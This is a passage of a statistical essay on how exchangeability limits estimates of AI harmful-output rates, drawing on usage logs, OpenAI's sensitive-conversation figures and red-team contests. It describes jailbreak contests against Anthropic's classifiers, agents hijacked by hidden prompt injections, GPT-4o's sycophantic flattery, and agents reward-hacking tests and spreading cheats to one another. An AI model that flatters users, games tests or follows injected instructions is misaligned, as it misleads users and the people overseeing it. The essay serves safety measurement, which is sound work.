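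The condition ensures that later observations keep providing information about the hidden baseline. If harmful outcomes become rare too quickly, even an endless sequence contains only limited evidence. A similar exact condition exists for outcomes with three or more possible values, as long as the number of values is finite. Roughly, however we divide the values into two groups, independent draws with these weights must keep producing values from both groups forever. The exact condition for infinitely many values is still unknown.

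This gives reweighting a foundation like the one de Finetti's theorem gives ordinary sampling, but the researcher has to know every weight and also make the one judgement that ordinary exchangeability requires, that order is irrelevant. The theory also requires all weights to be positive, so it excludes kinds of prompt that were impossible in 2023 and are common now. It covers only sequences, so data in which the same users or prompts recur would need a further extension.

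### Two bounds for unknown weights

A researcher who cannot estimate individual weights might still be willing to assume a limit on how much the two populations differ. The limit could be on the *total-variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the populations in the probability of any one event. Since "this conversation is harmful" is an event, a distance of at most d means that the harmful rate in deployment is at most the rate in the test plus d. The limit could instead be on the ratio w(x). If its largest value is at most B, no kind of conversation is more than B times as common in deployment as in the test, so the harmful rate in deployment is at most B times the rate in the test.

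| Tested rate | Highest deployment rate if the distance is at most 1% | Highest deployment rate if the ratio is at most 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.03% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 11% | 30% |

For a rare harm, limiting the ratio gives a far better bound than limiting the distance. A distance of 1 percent allows 1 percent of deployment to consist of a new kind of conversation that is always harmful, whereas a limit on the ratio rules out new kinds. However, a ratio of at most 3 allows two thirds of the test data to be of kinds that never occur in deployment, which would be a distance of 67 percent.

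Both bounds depend on the true rate on the test distribution, but the estimate of that rate has sampling error. Ten harmful replies in 100,000 give an observed rate of 0.01 percent but are compatible with a true rate of about 0.018 percent, which would raise the ratio bound from 0.03 to about 0.055 percent.

Both quantities are hard to estimate for text. Almost no long prompt appears twice, so even two samples from the same distribution would share hardly any prompts, and comparing the frequencies of individual prompts is useless. A classifier trained to tell old conversations from new ones can show that the distance is large, but not that it is small. At a distance of 1 percent, the best possible classifier would be right 50.5 percent of the time on an equal mixture of the two. A classifier that does better than that shows the distance must be larger, but if it does no better, a more accurate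 classifier might still exist. The largest ratio is even harder to estimate, because it can depend on a kind of conversation too rare to appear in either sample.

Comparing broad categories can at least show that a proposed limit on the difference between two populations is too low. In Hicke and Tomlinson's data, creative writing and programming together make up 36.1 percent of WildChat for less active users but 8.6 percent of Copilot, so the distance between those populations is at least about 27 percentage points. Travel is about five times as common in Copilot, so a limit of 3 on the ratio of frequencies is also too low. The differences between WildChat and today's ChatGPT could be larger or smaller.

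### Why the forecasts worked, and whether they would again

A distance of 27 percent would allow a deployment rate above 27 percent for even the rarest harm, yet OpenAI's forecasts were usually wrong by only a small factor. The bounds describe the worst case. The actual error from using the wrong mix of conversations is

$$\text{deployment rate}-\text{test rate}=\mathrm{Cov}\big(w(x),q(x)\big),$$

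where the covariance is over the test distribution. This follows from the reweighting formula, because the average weight is 1. A large change in the mix does no damage if the conversations that have become more common are no more and no less likely to go wrong than the rest. If a model makes up facts equally often when it discusses novels and holidays, WildChat's excess of creative writing does not matter for that category.

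One would expect a large covariance in agentic categories, because tool use has become much more common since 2023 and a model can lie about tools only when tools come up. That expectation fits the pattern of errors, although neither publication measured the covariance.

Sheahan and Carroll write that there was little reason to expect the method to work, given the age of the data and the likely shortage of sensitive conversations. Its success is evidence because they compared the forecasts with actual rates. But five models and 19 categories give at most 95 comparisons, all of which share one public dataset, one company's product and one grading system. Together they are close to a single observation of α for judging how well old public conversations stand in for current ones.

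The result may not carry over to other companies. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, and Williams and colleagues accept that the data may predict failures in those models better than in competitors' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated audit, the two methods gave nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring general quality. Even a correct ranking would not establish the failure rates, and the other companies' actual rates were not available for comparison.

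For ordinary chat with a similar OpenAI model, a researcher could reasonably use the observed errors as a rough margin of error. That margin isn't guaranteed, and it should be wider the more usage differs from that of 2023. The researcher also couldn't tell when WildChat stopped being a good substitute, because checking requires private data. Sheahan and Carroll ask AI companies to compare public datasets with their own traffic. If several companies published such comparisons for each new model, outsiders could estimate how much the error varies from case to case.

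## Rates per user and per message in ordinary use: ChatGPT's sensitive conversations

Unlike outside researchers, OpenAI can count what people actually write to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often users show signs of three mental health risks. It gives each estimate twice, as a share of users and as a share of messages:

| Signs of | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
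|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These October 2025 figures appear to be the latest of their kind, although OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes to how ChatGPT handles such conversations. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so 0.07 percent is about 560,000 people and 0.15 percent is about 1.2 million, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. The groups overlap because some people show more than one kind of sign.

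The figures describe users' messages, not ChatGPT's replies, so they are not harmful-output rates. If 1 percent of replies to messages with suicidal signs were harmful, those replies would make up only five in a million of all replies. OpenAI does not publish that percentage. It reports only how far undesired replies fell after an update to GPT-5, both in real traffic and on a test made of conversations likely to provoke failures. The last column follows from the old and new models' test scores:

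| Signs of | Fall in undesired replies, real traffic | Fall in undesired replies, difficult test |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 89% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 65% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% |

The test was right that all three rates would fall, but it overstated two of the improvements.

### Why the two shares differ

Suppose a user counts as affected after sending one sensitive message in a week. Then

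$$\text{share of messages}=\text{share of users}\times\frac{\text{sensitive messages per affected user}}{\text{all messages per active user}}.$$

For psychosis and mania, the last fraction is 0.01/0.07, or one seventh. If the average active user sent 21 messages a week, an affected user would send about three sensitive ones. This estimate is rough because the published shares are rounded, and the fraction could be anywhere from about 1/15 to 1/4. The calculation does not work for suicide because OpenAI's user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

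If messages about psychosis or mania were spread at random among users who each sent 21 messages, about 0.21 percent of users would send at least one. The actual figure is 0.07 percent, which would mean that the same people send several. Users therefore differ in how often they send such messages, as the β's in the Aldous–Hoover formula allow.

The share of users also depends on the length of the period. Suppose the total set of users stays the same for a year. If the same people showed suicidal signs every week, 0.15 percent of users would be affected over the year, compared with 7.8 percent if they were different people every week. The share of messages would be 0.05 percent in both cases.

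False alarms can distort the share of users more than the share of messages. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false alarms to detect enough real cases. Suppose its system wrongly flags one message in 100,000 for psychosis or mania. Those errors would make up a tenth of the flagged messages. But with 21 messages per user, the system could wrongly flag up to 0.021 percent of users, which is 30 percent of the published share of users.

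### Three rates from one log

Suppose a thousand light users send 10 messages each, with a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful reply to each message. Ten heavy users send 1,000 messages each, with a 1 percent chance per message. Each group sends 10,000 messages, but the expected number of harmful replies is 10 for the light users and 100 for the heavy users.

| Rate | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
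| Per message | 110/20,000 = 0.55% | What share of all replies are harmful? |
| Averaged over users | (1,000 × 0.1% + 10 × 1%)/1,010 = 0.11% | How risky is one message from a randomly chosen user? |
| Users with at least one harmful reply | About 20/1,010 = 2.0% | What share of people encounter harm? |

A developer needs the first rate to estimate how many harmful replies its reviewers will have to handle. The third is closest to what a public health official would want, and OpenAI reports this kind of rate for users. The pre-release forecasts for GPT-5.4 were of the first kind, because OpenAI sampled messages uniformly.

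Let N be a user's number of messages and p their chance of harm per message. The first two rates are related by

$$\text{rate per message}=E[p]+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(N,p)}{E[N]},$$

where the averages are over users. If heavy and light users had the same average risk, the covariance would be zero and the two rates would be equal. Here it adds 0.44 percentage points.

The rate per message is also harder to extend to new users, because it depends so much on the ten heavy ones. Weighting users by their number of messages gives an effective sample size of 20,000²/(1,000 × 10² + 10 × 1,000²), or about 40 users instead of 1,010. If one more heavy user had an unusually high rate, the rate per message could change noticeably.

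### Why a log is not a grid

In the full grid, the developer decides who tries which prompt, but in ordinary use people write their own. This leaves most of the grid empty, and the filled cells are not a random selection.

This changes the rate even if the users, prompts and chances of harm all stay the same. In the earlier example of casual and persistent users, the better model version has a harmful-output rate of 3 percent over the full grid, where a tenth of everyone's prompts are borderline. Now suppose everyone sends the same number of messages, but borderline prompts make up 5 percent of casual users' messages and 30 percent of persistent users'. Borderline prompts are still a tenth of all messages, but the rate rises to 4.2 percent.

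Row exchangeability, which lets an analyst reorder each user's messages separately, does not require users to share prompts. But it does not explain why some users send ten messages and others a thousand, and the reason can affect the estimated rate of harm. Suppose every message has a 10 percent chance of a harmful reply, and people leave after their first harmful reply or after ten messages, whichever comes first. The rate per message is still 10 percent, but averaging each person's observed rate gives about 24 percent, because people who encounter harm early have short histories and therefore high observed rates.

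The order of messages within a conversation also matters. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that the model's safety training can degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, after many messages, give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. In its October announcement, OpenAI reported over 95 percent reliability on long conversations selected for a higher likelihood of failure. This is evidence of progress, but the announcement does not define reliability. If it means that 95 percent of individual replies are acceptable, and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 replies has a 36 percent chance of containing no failures.

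A test of short conversations can therefore badly mislead about long ones. Suppose the chance of a harmful reply is 0.01 percent for each of the first 20 replies and 0.5 percent for each later one. A developer who tested only the early replies would forecast a 1 percent chance of at least one harmful reply in a conversation of 100 replies, when the true chance is 33 percent.

One solution is to treat whole conversations as the exchangeable units, which keeps the order within each one. If ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations, the unit must be a user's whole history. Donald and Swanson similarly describe a row of their grid as a single random variable whose value is a sequence. De Finetti's theorem then applies to users, and the developer can estimate the share of new users who will encounter harm over a period of the same length. The sample size is the number of users, however many messages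 they send.

### Why exchangeable grids cannot be sparse

Even the record of who sent what is unlikely to be separately exchangeable. Let Y_ij be 1 if user i has ever sent prompt j, and 0 otherwise. If this grid is part of an infinite separately exchangeable one, the share of filled cells converges to some number h(α), for the same reason that the share of harmful cells did. If h(α) is positive, the number of filled cells grows in proportion to users times prompts. If it is zero, every cell has zero probability of being filled, so the grid is empty. Orbanz and Roy state the equivalent result that an exchangeable network is either dense or has no links.

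Suppose 1,000 users each send 20 prompts that nobody else sends. The log then has 20,000 different prompts, and 0.1 percent of the 20 million user-prompt cells are filled. If a million users do the same, there are 20 million prompts, and only one cell in a million is filled. To keep the share at 0.1 percent, each user would have to send 20,000 of those prompts.

This does not undermine the developer's original test, because the developer fills every cell in it. It also does not rule out analysing users by topic. With 50 fixed topics, each user has a list of 50 counts, and de Finetti's theorem can apply to the lists. But extending results to new prompts within a topic still requires a judgement that the new prompts resemble the old ones.

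### Two models for sparse logs

Caron and Fox (2014), in *Sparse graphs using exchangeable random measures*, replace the numbered rows and columns with points on two lines. In a chat log, every user would have a position on one line and a weight wᵢ, and every prompt would have a position on the other and a weight vⱼ. The number of times user i sends prompt j follows a Poisson distribution with mean wᵢvⱼ, so

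$$P(\text{user }i\text{ sends prompt }j\text{ at least once})=1-e^{-w_iv_j}.$$

The symmetry now applies to intervals of the lines instead of individual users and prompts. Cutting each line into equal intervals and reordering them doesn't change any probability. Observing more of the log means observing longer intervals of both lines.

The network can be sparse if every stretch contains infinitely many points, almost all with tiny weights. Most of these users and prompts have no links at first, but more acquire one as the stretches grow. Caron and Fox prove this for networks with a single set of members. In one family of models, the number of links grows at most like the number of visible members to the power 2/(1 + s), where s is between 0 and 1. With s = 0.5, ten times as many visible members have at most roughly 22 times as many links, compared with 100 times in a dense network.

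A developer could use such a model to forecast how many new users, new prompts and repeated prompts will appear as a product reaches more people. The model does not describe harm, so the developer would have to add a harm rate for each link and assume that new links resemble old ones. The simple version also assumes that everyone chooses prompts in the same proportions, so a nurse would be no more likely than a programmer to ask about drug doses.

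More general models relax this assumption. According to *The Class of Random Graphs Arising from Exchangeable Random Measures* (2015), networks with this symmetry can include isolated links and "infinite stars" as well as a more interconnected part. In a chat log, someone who sends a single unique prompt would form an isolated link, and someone who keeps sending prompts that nobody else uses would form a star. Much of a real log probably consists of these two patterns.

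*Edge exchangeable models for network data* (Crane and Dempsey, 2016) instead uses each interaction, such as an email with its sender and recipients, as the unit. In a chat log, an interaction could be one message, along with its user, topic and whether the reply was harmful. The log is *edge exchangeable* if reordering the interactions does not change its probability. Crane and Dempsey prove a version of de Finetti's theorem for this case, in which the directing distribution assigns a probability to every possible interaction. The simplest form of the theorem excludes interactions that occur only once in an infinite log, so modelling the exact text of unique prompts requires a more general form.

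Under this assumption, the harmful share of past messages is an estimate of the rate per message in later ones, which is 0.55 percent in the worked example, but not of the average user's rate. Crane and Dempsey show that frequent participants tend to appear in the data earlier. In the example, the first message has a 50 percent chance of coming from a heavy user, although only 1 percent of users are heavy users. The first hundred people in a log are therefore not a random sample of its users.

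Crane and Dempsey also propose a specific model that forecasts how often new participants appear. With one user per message, n messages so far and V users seen, the model gives

$$P(\text{next message is from a new user})=\frac{\theta+\delta V}{\theta+n},$$

where θ and δ are numbers estimated from the data. With θ = 10 and δ = 0.5, the probability for the worked example is 2.6 percent. Each heavy user has about a 5 percent chance of sending the next message, and each light user about 0.05 percent. When δ is positive, the number of users eventually grows like n to the power δ. For a record of votes on Wikipedia, Crane and Dempsey estimated δ at 0.37, which implies that ten times as many votes would involve about 2.3 times as many people.

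*On edge exchangeable random graphs* (Janson, 2017) shows that Crane and Dempsey's general framework allows dense, sparse and extremely sparse networks. Edge exchangeability is still a demanding assumption for ChatGPT. It implies that a given user is equally likely to appear at any point in the log, but a person who joined in June could not have sent a message in January. Reordering individual messages also removes the effect of long conversations, so it would be better to treat a whole conversation as one interaction. *Hierarchical network models for structured exchangeable interaction processes* (2019) extends the approach to interactions with more structure.

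As *Edge-exchangeable graphs and sparsity* (2016) shows with an example, a network can be edge exchangeable without having the symmetry that Caron and Fox use. The right choice depends on what the developer wants to forecast:

| Model | What an analyst can reorder | What a developer could forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Separately exchangeable grid | Users and prompts | The rate if new users try new prompts in a full grid |
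| Caron and Fox | Equal intervals on the two lines | New users, prompts and links as the product reaches more people |
| Crane and Dempsey | Interactions | The rate per message and the chance that the next user is new |

### Replies that are safe for some users and harmful for others

All these rates assume that someone can tell whether a reply is harmful, but the harm may depend on who receives it. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and personal finance. Another language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, first without information about the user and then with a detailed profile. Health and finance professionals invented the profiles to represent people of low, medium and high vulnerability.

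Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe". For highly vulnerable users, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For users of medium vulnerability, scores for health advice fell by about one point, while those for financial advice hardly changed. For users of low vulnerability, scores were the same or slightly higher.

Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five facts about the user to the models' prompts. With five facts, the score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point lower than when the judge did not know the user's circumstances. Scores did not differ significantly between the facts that people said they would be most likely to mention and those that professionals considered most relevant, and the two lists were nearly the same.

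The size of the gap is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge's ratings against those of experts. Telling a judge that someone is vulnerable might lower its ratings even when the advice is suitable. Expert ratings would still leave some cases unresolved, because the clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The study also used just three profiles per level of vulnerability for each theme, too few to estimate how many real users receive unsafe advice.

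It does identify a problem that more data would not solve: a judge that sees only the reply gives identical replies the same mark in every row of the evaluation grid. The estimated difference between users is then zero, even if the actual difference is large. Suppose a tenth of users are highly vulnerable and a score of 3 counts as harmful. If every reply had the average score for its group, the true harmful-output rate would be 10 percent. A judge without profiles would report zero, and adding users would make the developer more confident in that figure.

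### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more *sycophantic*, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the offline tests had generally looked good and a small group of users who tried the model before the release seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

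The main failure was in what OpenAI measured. Its trial recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI does not say how it selected the trial users, but nothing in its account suggests they were unusual. If it chose them at random, they were exchangeable with other users at that time, and their approval was a fair basis for predicting other users' approval. But people can like an answer that flatters them or encourages a bad decision, so even a much larger trial with the same measures would have given OpenAI no estimate of how often the model was sycophantic.

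The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI thinks this probably contributed to the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The trial therefore used a measure that the model had been directly trained to improve. The offline tests used to decide on releases were also limited, because none specifically tracked sycophancy.

The length of the trial may have mattered too. In a statement reproduced in a forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A random sample of users supports a forecast for other users over the same period, but not for later months of use.

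Even with the right measure, a small trial would reveal little about the most vulnerable users. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.07 percent, 10,000 users would include about seven with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If none of the seven received a harmful reply, the true rate of harmful replies for such people could still be as high as 35 percent. A developer could include extra sensitive conversations in the test and reweight the results to estimate the overall rate.

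After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add the missing tests for sycophancy and allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the trial results look good. It also planned to let some users opt in to an early "alpha" test and give direct feedback. Volunteers might notice problems that don't show up in ratings, but they are less likely than a random sample to be exchangeable with other users.

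## Red-team contests: participants who adapt, select and learn from one another

People who volunteer to attack a model are even less like a random sample of its users. A *red team* is a group that tries to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. Developers often organise red-teaming as a contest with prizes and publish the numbers of attempts and successes. Readers can calculate a success rate from these numbers, but participants choose what to try, change their approach after each reply and sometimes copy one another.

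### Two trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two trials of classifiers, separate models that check users' prompts and Claude's replies and block dangerous ones. In both trials, participants received a list of forbidden questions and looked for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get detailed answers to all of them.

| | Invited programme | Public trial, February 2025 |
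|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90 percent interval 3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the research paper on the invited programme, reports that participants submitted 113 jailbreaks. None drew answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give, but more than 30 reached that level on the easiest question and four did on the hardest. Finding no universal jailbreaks therefore doesn't mean that the harmful-output rate was zero. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal,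 since a method that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a concerning gap.

In the public trial, participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the model, and four participants got past all eight questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak.

Even under the generous assumptions that the two groups were exchangeable and the trials identical, the first result gave no good reason to expect the second group to fail. With no successes among 183 people, the 95 percent upper bound on the share who would succeed is 1.6 percent. At that rate, 339 people would produce five or six successes on average, so one success was well within the range consistent with the first result. Counting hours leads to a similar conclusion. If people found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, 4,720 hours of work would still have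 a 28 percent chance of producing none.

### Volunteers and future attackers

Anthropic received 800 applications for the first programme and invited 405 people. A language model scored applicants for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted those with the highest scores. This selection makes the group more capable than the public and removes the people the safeguard is meant to stop. Sharma and colleagues accept that their participants represent only a subset of potential adversaries.

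Wider recruitment helps only partly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes an exercise that was open to every resident of a country and enrolled 457 people. The team still consisted of whoever happened to sign up, and the paper calls it "contingent" as well as large.

A later case shows how much the choice of attackers can matter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in a paid programme made 569,000 attempts on a newer version of the safeguard without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

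Even the count of participants can depend on the outcome. In the invited programme, Anthropic counted people as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, which would exclude anyone who got through without being blocked. In the public trial, the participant count of 339 equals the number of people who passed the first question, so it apparently leaves out everyone who tried that question and failed.

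### Prompts that depend on earlier replies

A participant who fails tries something different, and one who succeeds often tries the same thing again, so one person's attempts are not exchangeable. In the public trial, all four people who passed every question did so on the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to finish on any day, the probability would have been (2/7)⁴, or about 0.7 percent. An automatic grader also told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would not get feedback this quickly.

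To see how adaptive search affects the success rate, suppose there are 1,023 ways to phrase a forbidden request and exactly one works.

| What each person does | Average attempts per person | Success rate per attempt | People who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries one phrasing at random | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Tries phrasings in random order until one works | 512 | 0.2% | 100% |
| Rules out half of the remaining phrasings after each failure | 9 | 11% | 100% |
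| Does the same, then reuses the successful phrasing 91 times | 100 | 92% | 100% |

The model is the same in every row. Someone who makes the request once has a 0.1 percent chance of success, and most ordinary users never make it. A determined attacker always succeeds eventually. The success rate per attempt in a contest could be from 0.2 to 92 percent, depending on how participants search and how often they reuse a success, so it is a poor estimate of the chance of success for either kind of user.

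Researchers also disagree about what to count as a success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison in which one attack method succeeded 89 percent of the time and another 31 percent. The first method was counted as successful if any of 392 tries at a request worked, while the second got only one try. If each try independently had a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98 percent of the time. The two published figures therefore estimate different quantities, and the gap between them is weak evidence of which method is better.

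### Uneven skill and the effect of prizes

Participants differ greatly in skill. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a contest in which about 98 percent of the 217 active participants finished the first task but only about 34 percent solved the last.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a larger contest, in which people tried to hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in material the agents would read. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on these results.

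For agents that used software tools, the success rate was 4.82 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 4.68 to 4.96. An interval this narrow assumes that the attempts were roughly independent. Suppose that 20 of the 464 people made half of all attempts, and that personal success rates had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The sample would then be equivalent to about 77 equally active people, and the margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.14.

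The contest's comparisons between models are more trustworthy than its absolute rates. The organisers hid the models' names and gave each participant a different random order, so nobody could concentrate on a model with a weak reputation. Most models faced between 130 and 160 people. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as measures of security in deployment, because effort was uneven and participants could see more of each agent's situation than a real attacker usually can.

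Successes also grew roughly in proportion to attempts. This is compatible with individuals learning if, for example, they moved to harder tasks as they improved. For several models, successes came faster for a while, possibly because participants had found an effective method and were reusing it.

Prizes influence how people search for attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that divided $171,800 among people with the most, the fastest and the first successes. Rewarding the most successes encourages people to reuse a method that works, as in the last row of the table above, but they have more reason to explore when the prize is for the first success.

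Anthropic's invited programme rewarded an answer once it had half the detail of an unguarded model's, so participants had little reason to improve it further. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading rather than defeating the safeguard. The public trial had no cash prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, so some of the later success may reflect greater effort.

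### Changes to the system between trials

The first trial tested a prototype that would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a real product. Anthropic then revised the classifiers to refuse much less, and the public trial also used different questions. In the Aldous–Hoover formula, these changes alter the shared factor α. Even if Anthropic had drawn both groups of participants at random from the same population, the first trial would have been evidence about a different system from the one in the public trial.

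The same difficulty affects comparisons between later versions. Cunningham and colleagues count "high-risk vulnerabilities", methods that answered at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Single new classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
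| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The production version's rate is about a quarter of the previous generation's, but the counts are small. If both systems had the same true rate and attempts were independent, the production version would still have about a 15 percent chance of accounting for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities, given its share of the attempts. Dependence between attempts weakens the evidence further.

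Anthropic also changed the contest before testing the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for methods that answered fewer questions. Readers cannot use the table alone to separate the effects of these changes from those of better classifiers.

### Repairing the prompts that worked

After a contest, a developer may train the model to refuse the prompts that succeeded. In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) tested how far such repairs extend. They trained small models from three families on 47 jailbreak prompts, then sampled ten responses to each of 2,999 other prompts. How often a model refused a prompt depended on its distance from the nearest training prompt, measured with the numerical representations that models use for text. The repair protected against nearby prompts much more than distant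 ones. It might generalise further in larger models, and the study relied on a single model to judge the responses.

Wang and colleagues also use a simple game to show why this range matters. An evaluator has five prompts, evenly spaced around a circle, and tries one per round. After each round, the trainer repairs that prompt and one other point, a third of the circle away from a point already repaired. If a repair protects less than 1/15 of the circle on each side, the extra repairs never reach another of the evaluator's prompts, so the evaluator finds a failure in all five rounds. If the range is slightly larger, the evaluator finds failures in only three rounds.

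Repairing the model also makes tested and untested prompts no longer exchangeable. Suppose a contest produces 1,000 prompts, of which 100 succeed, and new prompts from similar participants would succeed at the same 10 percent rate. The developer trains the model on the 100 successful prompts until it refuses them all. A retest on the original 1,000 prompts gives a success rate of zero. If the training also stops a fifth of the new prompts that would have succeeded, the success rate on new prompts is 8 percent. The rates differ because the developer has fitted the model to the contest prompts and not to the new ones.

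To avoid this, the developer can set aside a random part of the prompts before the repair. Since training uses neither the held-out prompts nor the new ones, the two remain exchangeable, and a test on the held-out set would give about 8 percent. The developer should split the data by participant, because one person's prompts are often variations on a single idea. Cunningham and colleagues did this for a test set of about 7,000 exchanges, taken only from red-teamers with no exchanges in the training data. They then used the same set to choose the weights for combining classifiers, which makes the results for those combinations slightly optimistic.

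A held-out set loses its value if the developer keeps using its results to repair the model. It also supports conclusions only about further prompts from similar participants, not about attackers who use methods that nobody in the contest tried.

### Influence between participants

Participants may also learn from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this with AI agents instead of people. Each agent received a programming problem with a test that no correct program could pass, and instructions not to cheat. When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

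Agents may behave alike because they were already similar, rather than because they influenced one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* raises this problem about agents that used a message board to share ways to cheat. They would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments address the problem by controlling what agents saw. Adding a single accepted cheat to the record of teammates' work raised one model's cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated.

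Small changes to the shared conditions also had large effects. When the instructions included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents cheated without seeing any teammate's work. Without that sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. When honest agents gave no warnings, cheating on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Warnings kept it at 12 percent. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

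Such contagion is compatible with exchangeability. Suppose an analyst places the agents in a network at random and numbers them without regard to their positions. Renumbering the agents then changes no probabilities, even though they influence one another. Draws from Pólya's urn are similarly exchangeable, although each one affects the next. The rounds are not exchangeable, because cheating increases over time.

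Contagion shows up mainly as variation between runs. Suppose an accepted cheat appears early in 10 percent of runs, after which 94 percent of agents cheat, while in the other runs only 4 percent do. The average over many runs is 13 percent, but the rate in a single run is almost always close to either 4 or 94 percent. Each run is in effect one draw of the shared factor α, so a run with little cheating is a poor guide to the next run, even if it includes many agents.

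With 12 runs of 256 agents, the standard error of the average would be about 8 percentage points, whereas treating all 3,072 agents as independent would give 0.6. Vaid's results show how much runs can differ, since on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. A contest whose participants share their methods is likewise a single run, however many people take part.

### Finding failures and estimating rates

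Many red-teamers would reply that they are trying to find failures, not estimate rates. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming can serve as an "existence proof" without measuring anything. One successful attack proves that a safeguard can fail, whoever found it and however long they searched, so the proof doesn't require exchangeability. By this standard, Anthropic's public trial was a success. The invited programme was also useful, because participants exposed a fault in the software around the classifiers.

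This is a good defence of red-teaming, but not of every conclusion people draw from it. A developer who says that few attackers will succeed, or that a new system is safer than an old one, is making a claim about rates.

A contest could support such a claim if its organisers first decided which rate to estimate, such as the share of people in a particular pool who would find a universal jailbreak within 20 hours, given a stated prize and level of feedback. They would draw participants at random from the pool, prevent them from communicating, and keep the system and grader unchanged. Each person's whole search would count as one observation, so it would not matter that later prompts depend on earlier replies. If none of 300 people succeeded, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share would be about 1 percent.

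To compare two systems, the organisers could assign participants to them at random, but they would also have to check the grader separately on each system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and a grader correctly classifies 80 percent of the responses from each. Because the grader makes different kinds of error on the two systems, its labels give success rates of 46 percent for one and 60 percent for the other.

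If participants can share methods, the organisers need several separate contests to learn how much the rate varies. A 20-hour limit also restricts the claim to attackers who spend at most 20 hours. In Anthropic's later programme, the only universal jailbreak of the single new classifier took about 100 hours to find.

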